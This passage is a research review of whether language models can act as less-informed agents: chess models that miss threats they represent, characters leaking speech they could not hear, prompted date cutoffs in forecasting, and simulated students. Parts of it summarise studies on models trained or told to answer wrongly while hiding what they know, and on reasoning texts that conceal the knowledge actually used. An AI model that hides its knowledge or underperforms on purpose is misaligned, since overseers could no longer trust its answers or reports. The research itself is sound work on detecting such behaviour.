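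| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

These percentages apply only to the selected positions. The selection guarantees that Maia-2 fails at its lowest setting and succeeds at its highest, so the 14.4% is not its success rate in ordinary games. The results also don't cover positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where the knowledge may really be missing.

Because retraining supplied the right answers, the new layer may have reached 82.8% by learning from them how to handle low-rating states, instead of using information those states already contained. To test this, the researchers trained the layer only on states from the highest rating, where the original network already finds these moves, and applied it to states from the other ratings. It still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. So the layer needed almost no training on low-rating states, and a rule that works at the highest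 rating also works on them.

When the researchers tested each new layer on positions selected for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original Maia-2 in every band from 1200 up. This suggests that the new layers were not better at chess in general.

That result also fits a less impressive explanation. Each layer was trained only on positions in which the best move deals with its concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, dealing with it means capturing on e5, so a layer that has learned to favour captures there will do well on test positions selected in the same way and badly on others. Its output still depends on using the state to identify which piece can make the capture, so the low-rating state must contain a lot of useful information. But the researchers' selection of positions had in effect supplied the kind of move to look for. A single output layer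 trained on all the concepts together would be a harder test.

Amplifying features requires no retraining, and the weak result for random features shows that just disturbing the network doesn't produce the same gain. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the gain must come from features that were already active at the low rating. This is probably the best evidence that Maia-2 represents the threats it fails to act on. However, the researchers chose the relevant concept and tuned the amplification strength on training positions, and more than half of the positions in the lowest band remained unsolved.

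Karvonen improved a model's play without specifying which concept mattered. He subtracted the model's average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from its average in 2,000 high-skill games, then added the difference to its activations throughout new games. When games began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the weakest Stockfish setting from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had made the game look like one between weak players, and that the model continued in that style. The improvement shows that the weights hold more skill than the model was using. It doesn't show that the weaker state already contained the better move, because the change affects everything the model computes afterwards.

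### Language models that give wrong answers

Language models trained to make mistakes give similar results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, "Bob" accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still mostly indicated the correct answer on Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers in how well true statements were ranked above false ones.

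A probe can pass this kind of test just by reading the model's answer and reversing it, if there are only two possible answers and the model always gives the wrong one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found that one such probe scored 98.5% but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on dishonest ones.

Dingeto therefore used questions with several options and compared the model's internal state at each option. Across eight models told to answer wrongly, this method identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, but only 28% to 40% of the time on questions the models didn't know. Its accuracy also fell to about that level after training designed to remove the knowledge, so the method can detect missing knowledge. Nobody has shown this for the chess probes. The case closest to a simulated novice was a model trained to imitate a weaker one. For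 that model, the method identified the right option for 63% of the answers the model was hiding, compared with 34% for unknown questions.

Role-play can also leave what a model internally represents as true largely unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. With a detailed persona prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. Yet a probe for truth scored the period's false beliefs, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, close to other false statements on the same topics. Training the model on 300 answers in character moved these beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true. A more thorough method of character training moved them 12% of the way, and the model then defended them 62% of the time when challenged, up from 14%. More thorough training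 may therefore start to change what the model represents as true.

A conversation alone can sometimes do this too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3. After they told the model it was "opposite day", the probe's readings reversed. A second probe, trained to be robust to this trick, still gave reversed readings during role-play about the model's consciousness or the power of chakras. The readings reversed for questions about the role-play's topic but mostly held for basic science facts. When the model argued both sides of the consciousness question, the readings switched back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

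The language-model evidence matches the chess results for general facts, but less clearly for the facts a role is about. A model playing a pupil who misunderstands averages might change its internal record of how averages work while leaving the rest of its mathematics alone. Nobody knows whether this happens, because none of these experiments examined a language model's internals while it was prompted to play a beginner.

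For simple threats in chess, the evidence suggests that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. A player rated 1100 who leaves a piece to be taken has usually not noticed the threat. Maia-2 can make the same blunder even though its internal state contains enough information to detect the threat. A different output layer can often turn that same state into the move that saves the piece.

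## Can a model set aside what a character does not know?

At a low rating, Maia-2 often fails to act on information in its internal state. A language model playing a character has to do something similar on purpose. If someone mentions where the keys are while the character is in another room, the model must write the character's lines as if it hadn't read that sentence.

### People who know too much

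People have trouble with a related task, estimating what less informed people would predict. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in. They estimated the first group's average prediction and earned money for coming within 10% of it.

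The extra number is useless for this task, so the best strategy is to ignore it. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people failed to do so with a weight, w:

estimate = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's average prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted $3.40 a share and the company earned $3.66. An informed student who thinks the first group predicted $3.53 has a w of 0.5. Someone who ignores the actual figure has a w of 0, and someone who assumes everybody knew it has a w of 1.

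The informed students' estimates of the first group's predictions leaned towards the actual earnings. Telling them after each guess what the first group had predicted made no difference. The bias was about half as large among students who also traded assets whose payout depended on the first group's predictions, perhaps because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Another group, who didn't know the actual earnings, guessed the first group's predictions without consistent bias, so knowing the earnings caused the informed students' bias.

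Knowing how a story ended has a similar effect. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read an added sentence saying the British had won put it at 57%. Other students read false endings and also rated those outcomes as more likely. Across 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

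Fischhoff then told 80 students how each story ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people overestimated what others had known.

The most famous demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment, in which some people tapped out well-known songs and others tried to name them. The tappers expected the listeners to succeed half the time. The listeners named 3 songs out of 120, according to the blog post *Music Monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019). In a study of practical skill, Hinds (1999) found that experts underestimated both novices' errors and the time novices would need, according to the consulting website Think Insights.

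*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) describes the task Birch and Bloom (2007) used to study false beliefs. Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to a different box and rearranges the boxes, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each box first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red box gave that box a 34% chance, while those who knew only that the sister had moved the violin gave it 23%.

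Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment seven times, mostly with larger groups, and the difference shrank from 11 percentage points to about 5, or from 0.47 to 0.20 standard deviations. In one of the seven, people who knew that the violin was in a purple box also gave the red box a higher rating, which knowledge of the violin's true location can't explain. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another attempt, which failed.

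The evidence on hindsight is stronger but still mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication (890 participants, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations) and two failed ones.

Psychologists disagree about why people have trouble setting aside what they know. People may be unable to suppress the knowledge, or they may assume that an answer that comes easily to them would occur to anyone. Knowledge can also change which evidence seems important. Fischhoff's students rated how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7 among students who believed the British had won, and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) calls for new tests that could distinguish these explanations.

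### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

Video games and simulations now use language models to write characters' lines. The software keeps a record of the scene, including who said what, who could hear it and which languages each character speaks. It passes this record to the model, so the model has information that the character lacks. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether the extra information gets into the character's lines. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model's character doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks the character what the mechanics said.

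A character who mentions a warehouse might just be guessing, since it is an obvious place to hide something. Zhang therefore gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version, and the foil if it names one from the other version. The measure is

net use = share of replies naming the target − share naming the foil

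Suppose the hiding place is a basement in one version and a church in the other, and a model that ignores the Spanish says "basement" in 10% of its replies to both. "Basement" is the target in the first version and the foil in the second, so these replies cancel out and net use is zero. A net use of 100 percentage points means that every reply names the fact from its own version and none names the fact from the other.

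Zhang tested 11 open-weight models. Average net use was 67 points when the record showed that the character didn't speak the language, and 72 points when it marked English speech as inaudible to the character. Every model was above 45 points in both cases.

Most of these models could still state the character's limits correctly. When Zhang asked them, outside the role, whether the character could hear and understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. Even in the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was 68 points. For inaudible speech, nine of the 11 were as reliable. The other two often misread the marker, which accounts for some of their leaks. In one reply, a character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was.

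Net use varied with the companion's question. It was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, but still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

In a second set of scenes, Zhang added actions the character couldn't see and private messages the character couldn't read. With newly invented characters, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for unseen actions and 72 for private messages. The hidden facts also influenced what characters did. Four of the models chose which of two places the character would search. Moving the object to one of the places made the character 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to look there, though the character couldn't have known about the move. A simulation of how rumours spread, for example, would go badly wrong if its characters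 acted on conversations they never heard.

Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters miss. Models would then be more familiar with continuing a scene from an all-seeing position. Consistent with this, they leaked almost as much when they wrote the line as the scene's author (76 and 81 points for foreign and unheard speech) as when they played the character (82 and 87). Another possible cause is that post-training rewards models for answering questions, and the companion is asking one. Zhang's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

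### Which models leak, and when

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. The five used the speech in about 99% of replies when the character could understand it, so their low scores didn't come from refusing to talk about it. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points for foreign speech and 36 when the record included an explicit note that the character hadn't understood it.

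Larger models didn't always leak less. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters, the smallest size, to 83 at 9 billion. The smallest model may leak less partly because it understands less of what it reads. In the Gemma 4 family, net use rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 at 12 billion parameters, then fell to 46 at 31 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, still leaked about as much as some of the small ones, with 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for unheard speech.

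Reasoning before the reply helped a few models a lot. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut net use for foreign speech from 26 points to 3. For Qwen3.8-27B, net use for unheard speech fell from 73 to 18. Most other open-weight models barely improved, and GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, with net use for foreign speech rising from 63 to 89.

A model that ignores unheard speech in one test may use it in another. Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in the first set of scenes but almost none in the second. To find out why, Zhang took the second set's prompts and replaced their system prompt, character description, scene layout and question with those from the first set. The table shows net use of unheard speech before and after all four changes.

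| Model | Original prompts | All four features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Rearranging the scene record alone raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to about 60 points, and to 96 on new scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing the character description had the largest effect, raising net use from 9 points to 68. Neither change affects how well the character can hear. These two models seem to have learned to respect the limit in certain kinds of prompt, so a good result in one format is weak evidence about results in another. The four proprietary models at the bottom of the table did well in both formats, although Zhang tried only a few.

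### Keeping the fact out of the prompt

Telling the models more firmly what the character didn't know helped only partly. Stating that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points on average, but six of the 11 open-weight models remained between 39 and 69.

Zhang also had models first list what the character could perceive and understand, and then answer from the list. This cut leaks by 65% on average and had little effect on the models' use of speech the character could understand. The method works only if the list leaves out what the character could not perceive or understand, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

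The most reliable remedy was to have software replace each event that the character can't perceive with whatever the character could still observe, before calling the model. For example, "Alex hides a glove in the church" becomes "Alex appears to put something away." Across all 11 open-weight models, this reduced average net use from 61 points to zero, while characters still used the information they were entitled to. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the software kept it in.

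Filtering requires an accurate record of what each character can perceive. Zhang's scenes were short and contained one hidden fact each, so this record was easy to keep. In a long story, a character might work out a secret from several remarks that don't reveal it individually, and the software would have to detect when that had happened.

Filtering the prompt also cannot remove what the model learned in training. That is the knowledge that matters when simulating a struggling pupil, an ordinary survey respondent, or a person who lived before some event the model has read about.

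### Telling a model to forget everything after a date

Researchers who test forecasting have to wait for an event before they can score a forecast of it. If a model could simulate a person who knows nothing about events after 2022, they could score its forecasts of 2023 immediately.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Some of the events were settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. The others were settled after every model's cutoff. Li and colleagues told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023 and scored each forecast with

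Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both sets.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the events they could have read about than on the others. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars take up much more of the training text. In one blatant failure, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which came after the date limit.

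Li and colleagues have good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with average scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 provide another check, because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes or only the events leading up to them, but it had been instructed to use neither.

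A possible flaw in this experiment is that developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months after the official one. A later cutoff would make the models look better on supposedly unknown events, so the true leak would be larger than the measured one.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found that 98.8% of the reasoning texts from models trained to reason didn't mention anything after the date limit. Yet these models had a larger gap between the two sets of questions than the others (0.097 against 0.067). Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap to reinforcement learning, which rewards reaching the right answer. However, they compared only three reasoning models with six others, and the models differ in many other ways.

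Prompted cutoffs work better when a question is directly about the forbidden fact than when the answer only depends on it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests the indirect case with 689 questions that never mention the later event. For example, a model confined to 2019 and asked whether the spring of 2020 would be a good time to open a restaurant might advise against it because of the pandemic, even if it never mentions one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompted cutoffs are much less effective on such indirect questions, and that asking the model to think step by step can weaken them further.

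The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model leaks. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models leaked less when told not to use information from after a given date than when told to assume that today was that date, such as 1 May 2009. Both instructions set the same limit, but the second leaves the model to infer that it should not use later information.

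### Models that never read the later text

A developer can avoid the problem by training a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model of 13 billion parameters trained only on text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Its developers also measured how improbable short descriptions of historical events were according to the model. In the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that this improbability increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

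This ignorance also makes later text harder for the models to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the prediction loss of several such models in bits per byte. Talkie's loss was 1.14 on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41%. The loss of a smaller model with a 1913 cutoff rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Missing facts can't be the only reason, since vocabulary and style also change over time.

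In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has never read about the later world is also better at writing as someone from the past. They compared talkie with recent general models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. A typical question asks for a short passage that an Indian nationalist historian might have written in 1922. They scored the models in two ways, and the best-scoring model depended on the method.

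The first way was to check whether a model gave an authentic answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best, ranking the authentic answer first on 40% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 11% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger model trained on modern text. On questions that call for a longer passage, the figures were 25% and 9%. Neither of these last two figures is impressive, because with three to seven wrong options a random guess would be right roughly 12% to 25% of the time.

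The second way was to let the models write their own answers, and the modern models scored much higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 71 for writing passages and the version of talkie trained to follow instructions scored 33, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-6 Astra also scored 96 on knowledge questions, some of which test whether a model declines to give information that nobody had at the time. So a strong modern model can usually respect a date limit when the question draws attention to it, as in the work on prompted cutoffs.

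The modern models' remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. Underwood and colleagues found implausibly pious women and too many "thees" and "thous" in the dialogue. The researchers also showed reasoning models their own poor answers next to authentic ones, and the models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.

Models have clearly improved since *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), in which judges found fewer than two thirds of prompted imitations plausible. In *Chronologic*, the score for writing passages rose from 26 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 72 for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Still, the 2025 paper describes training on period text alone as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. That guarantee holds only if the training texts are dated correctly, and it covers only what happened after the latest of them. Talkie was trained on text up to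 1930, so to write as someone from 1850 it must set aside eighty years of later knowledge. On average, its instruction-following version wrote in a style about 13 years later than the requested date.

### How well the human term fits

In the human experiments, people misjudge what someone else knows or would think. Newton's tappers believed that half the songs were recognisable. Most of Zhang's models judge the character correctly and then write a line that contradicts that judgement. A person would make the same error by saying that a friend speaks no Spanish and then, playing that friend, translating a Spanish conversation. None of the human experiments described here could have detected this error, because none asked people to speak as the less informed person. The term fits both results, but the explanations offered for people, such as mistaking an answer that comes easily for an obvious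 one, don't account for a model that has correctly identified what the character missed.

The term fits the forecasting experiment better. Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and Li and colleagues gave models almost the same instruction. In both cases, the outcome still influenced the answers. The 52% of the gap that remained is loosely comparable to Camerer's w, though it measures a difference in scores rather than a shift in estimates. Fischhoff's students were largely unaware of the influence. Nobody can say whether anything similar is true of the models, because their written reasoning showed no sign of the knowledge whether or not it had affected the answers.

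Asking people what a novice knows is a good way to detect the human bias, because the bias shows up in their answers. Many models would answer correctly and still reveal the secret in their next line. Developers therefore need to test what the character says and does, preferably with twin scenes and in the prompt format the finished product will use.

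## Can language models make the mistakes real students make?

A model playing a pupil who can't add fractions has to set aside what it learned in training, because filtering the prompt can't remove that knowledge. How well it must do this depends on what the simulated pupil is for, and Yuan and colleagues set out the main uses. Estimating how hard a test will be requires a simulated class that gets each question wrong as often as real pupils would. If the simulation is used to write the wrong options for a multiple-choice question, it must also produce errors that real pupils make.

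Simulated pupils have to do more in conversation. Trainee teachers practise on them because real classrooms offer few chances to rehearse. These teachers need a pupil whose understanding changes with the teaching, and who may be too anxious to ask for help. Developers of automated tutors also need a pupil who can be taught, because they can train a tutor by rewarding explanations that help the simulated pupil. If the pupil improves after any explanation, the tutor is rewarded for bad explanations as well as good ones. Simulated customers and patients raise similar problems.

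### One misconception in several problems

Capable models have difficulty playing learners. Yuan and colleagues trace this competence paradox to a language model's inability to forget a method on request. They therefore want developers to state in advance what the simulated pupil knows, what causes its errors and how its knowledge changes. The model's errors must then be consistent and explained by the stated gaps, and it must show normal competence everywhere else.

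A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. If the pupil is consistent, they should also answer 5/14 for 2/7 + 3/7, even though that sum is easy for anyone who knows the right method. They should get 2/5 again in a word problem about adding half a pizza and a third of a pizza.

If the simulated pupil answered 3/7 to 1/2 + 1/3, that would be just as wrong, but the stated gap wouldn't explain it. The pupil's explanation has to fit the gap too, so it shouldn't mention common denominators. Outside the gap, the pupil should do as well as others at the same level. For example, the pupil should correctly answer 1/6 to 1/2 × 1/3, because multiplying the tops and the bottoms is the right method there.

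These requirements describe an unusually consistent student. A real child might use the wrong rule on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, so a model that meets the requirements perfectly follows its instructions well but might still not resemble any child. Many experiments on simulated students check only whether the model follows the instructions.

### Which questions students find hard

The persona prompts in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* barely changed how many questions the models got right. The paper also had 21 models judge each question's difficulty directly, given the correct answer. The 4,183 questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The true difficulty ratings came from real test-takers' results.

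The rank correlation between estimated and true difficulty averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT maths. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The models' estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale, and the stronger models agreed with one another more than with the students.

Asking a model to estimate difficulty from the viewpoint of a weak, average or strong student improved individual estimates in some cases and worsened them in others. Averaging the estimates from all the prompts, including one with no student in it, raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* attributes this improvement to random errors cancelling out, since no single prompt produced a convincing student.

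Models may predict the difficulty of test questions better by answering them in the role of students than by estimating difficulty directly. On the US national maths assessment, Acquaye and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' direct estimates and actual difficulty (−0.14 to 0.14). The success rates of their role-played classes tracked real students' success rates more closely. A simulated class can apparently help show which questions are hard even if its individual students are not realistic.

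### What students get wrong in conversation

The particular mistake a student makes matters to a tutor. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 online conversations between human tutors and British middle-school students working on maths problems. They gave a model the real conversation up to some point, had it write the student's next message, and compared that with what the student actually wrote.

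Their simulators included prompted commercial models and small Llama models they had trained on 1,147 of the conversations. The table shows how often the simulated message was of the same type as the real one (such as an answer, a question or an admission of not understanding) and, when the real student made an error, how often the simulator made the same one.

| Simulator | Same type of message | Same error |
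|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, student's personality described | 53% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, similar conversation as an example | 51% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 67% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, told how this student behaves | 51% | 18.7% |

In the last row, GPT-4.1 was deliberately given an unfair advantage. Its prompt summarised the student's behaviour in the whole conversation, including errors still to come, but it still reproduced fewer than a fifth of them. People who had taught maths checked some of the simulators on a sample of messages and found a similar pattern, with 4% for simple instructions, 6% for a trained model and 24% for the model given the summary.

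All the simulators answered correctly too often, and the prompted ones did so more than the trained ones. This helped the prompted simulators on another measure, whether the simulated and real students were both right or both wrong, because the real students usually answered correctly.

Simulators' low rate of making the same errors as students is partly unavoidable, because the students themselves wouldn't always repeat those errors. But this random variation doesn't explain why simulators make too few errors overall.

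Training on real conversations made the models' style more realistic but overcorrected. Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average, while GPT-4.1 with an example conversation wrote 10.9 and a trained Llama model wrote 2.3. The trained models also rarely asked questions, while the prompted ones asked too many. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that the trained models' messages are short because the models always choose the most probable next word. Since 62% of real messages are three words or shorter, the most probable reply is nearly always short. When they sampled at random instead, the messages became longer and more varied but matched the real ones less well, a trade-off that chess programs also face.

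### Describing the pupil's knowledge in detail

The prompt "Act as a weak student" leaves the model to work out what a weak student would get wrong, while a detailed knowledge profile specifies the errors. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils with such profiles. One pupil, a third-grader called Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he thinks that 325 − 74 = 351. His profile also lists what he can do, such as subtracting within 20, and records that he doesn't understand borrowing.

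Raphael was supposed to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, without knowing that this was a mistake. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but he correctly answered 295. In another conversation, he told the teacher that he had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger.

Xu and colleagues counted 488 departures from the pupils' profiles in 3,339 messages from three simulated pupils, or about one for every seven messages. The rate across all lessons must be lower, because they chose the 130 conversations for containing at least one departure. The pupil showed knowledge or used methods it shouldn't have had in 67% of the departures in subtraction, 55% in a fifth-grade science lesson and 37% in first-grade addition. In 8% to 12% of departures, the pupil noticed or corrected an error it should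 have kept. The pupils also sometimes failed at things their profiles said they could do.

The researchers then went back to moments in the subtraction and science conversations where GPT-5.3-chat had leaked, and asked it the teacher's question again. On the subtraction questions, the model leaked 62% of the time without the preceding conversation and 90% of the time with that conversation in its instructions. On the science questions, it leaked 22% and 47% of the time, respectively. A simulated pupil that doesn't leak on a written quiz may therefore still leak in a lesson.

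More capable models generally leaked less. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, because the researchers had selected cases it failed. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort slightly reduced its leaks on isolated questions but increased them in conversation. By contrast, more reasoning had greatly helped some models ignore speech their characters couldn't hear.

All these figures measure agreement with a profile. No real third-grader answered the same questions, so the figures don't show how often a child with Raphael's misconception would also get 295.

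Detailed instructions can work much better on multiple-choice questions. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, divided fourth-grade maths into four skills and fifth-grade maths into three. They told Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o which skills a student had and which were missing, covering every possible combination. For each simulated student they then calculated

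error = √(average over skills of (k − a)²)

where k is 1 for a skill the student should have and 0 for a missing one, and a is the share of questions on that skill the model got right. A model that scores 50% on every skill has an error of 0.5. Instructions alone, or examples of right and wrong answers alone, gave errors between 0.46 and 0.59. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.08 for fourth grade and 0.12 for fifth.

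Claude followed the profiles most closely. Its accuracy on missing skills fell to 8% of its normal level in fourth grade and 16% in fifth, while its accuracy on other skills stayed near normal. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were less selective. When the profile lacked fourth-grade fractions, GPT-4o still got 38% of those questions right, while Claude got none right.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants a realistic student, because the questions had four options and a pupil who knows nothing about fractions and guesses will get about 25% right. Scoring zero requires either a misconception that leads to a wrong option every time or enough knowledge to avoid the right one. A real pupil who had mastered two of the four skills and guessed on the others would have an error of √((0.25² + 0.25²)/4), or about 0.18, on this measure, which is worse than the models' 0.08. The benchmark shows that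 models can fail selectively when told exactly what to fail, but they get a better score by failing more reliably than an ignorant pupil would. Apartsin and colleagues did not compare the models with real students.

### Blending a weak model with a strong one

Different levels of ability are also hard to simulate with prompts. In *PS²*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that gave small Llama models more or less of the relevant knowledge, depending on the simulated student's level. On maths questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, the simulated students at the lowest level were the most accurate. The researchers suggest that the long descriptions in the prompts distracted the models from the questions.

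Their own method replaces the description with a dial. They took a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on wrong solutions that GPT-4o had written to illustrate misunderstood concepts and badly executed procedures. To produce each token, the system combines this weak model's scores for the possible tokens with those of a stronger Llama model:

combined score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

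It then converts the combined scores into probabilities in the usual way. The student is the weak model at p = 0 and the strong model at p = 1.

For example, a question might have two possible answers, each a single token. The strong model scores the correct answer 3 points above the wrong one, which gives it a probability of 95%. The weak model scores it 1 point below, for a probability of 27%. At p = 0.5, the correct answer is ahead by 1 point and has a probability of 73%. At p = 0.25, the scores are equal, and the simulated student is right half the time. If the researchers know a real group's average score, they try many values of p and keep the one that most closely reproduces it.

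Liu and colleagues compared the results with 443,433 answers from 5,533 real students to 422 Eedi questions. The correlation between simulated and real difficulty was 0.44 when the strong model was a Llama model with three billion parameters. It was 0.38 for prompts that named an ability level, 0.31 for the plain model, and 0.11 for prompts with knowledge descriptions. The method also produced higher accuracy at each higher ability level, with up to seven levels, while both kinds of prompt sometimes made weaker students score higher than stronger ones.

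The method performed less consistently on short written answers to science questions. On new questions in familiar subjects, it predicted difficulty better than the prompts did. In unfamiliar subjects, prompting the smaller model with an ability level gave a higher linear correlation (0.27 against 0.22). Taken together, the simulated answers were statistically somewhat closer to real students' answers, but this doesn't show that a simulated student at a given level made that level's typical mistakes. The mistakes used in training were based on GPT-4o's account of how students go wrong, so turning the dial can correct the number of mistakes but not any errors in that account.

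### Training on real students' records

Using real records avoids that problem. *SMART* (2025) trains simulated students to follow a stated ability level, then estimates each question's difficulty from a large number of their answers. *StudentSim* simulates individual learners. Because one learner rarely provides enough data, it first trains a four-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of 100 to 200 people in a subject, then trains a separate copy for each of 60 others: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students.

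They scored the simulators on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well a simulator matches the student's response to a new problem: the move played, the maths option chosen, or the rate and kinds of error in an essay. Responsiveness is how often the simulator gives the correct response after a wrong one and some guidance from a tutor.

| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
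|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.515 | 0.232 | 0.907 | 0.719 |
| English writing | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.642 | 0.595 |
| Maths | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.918 | 0.710 |

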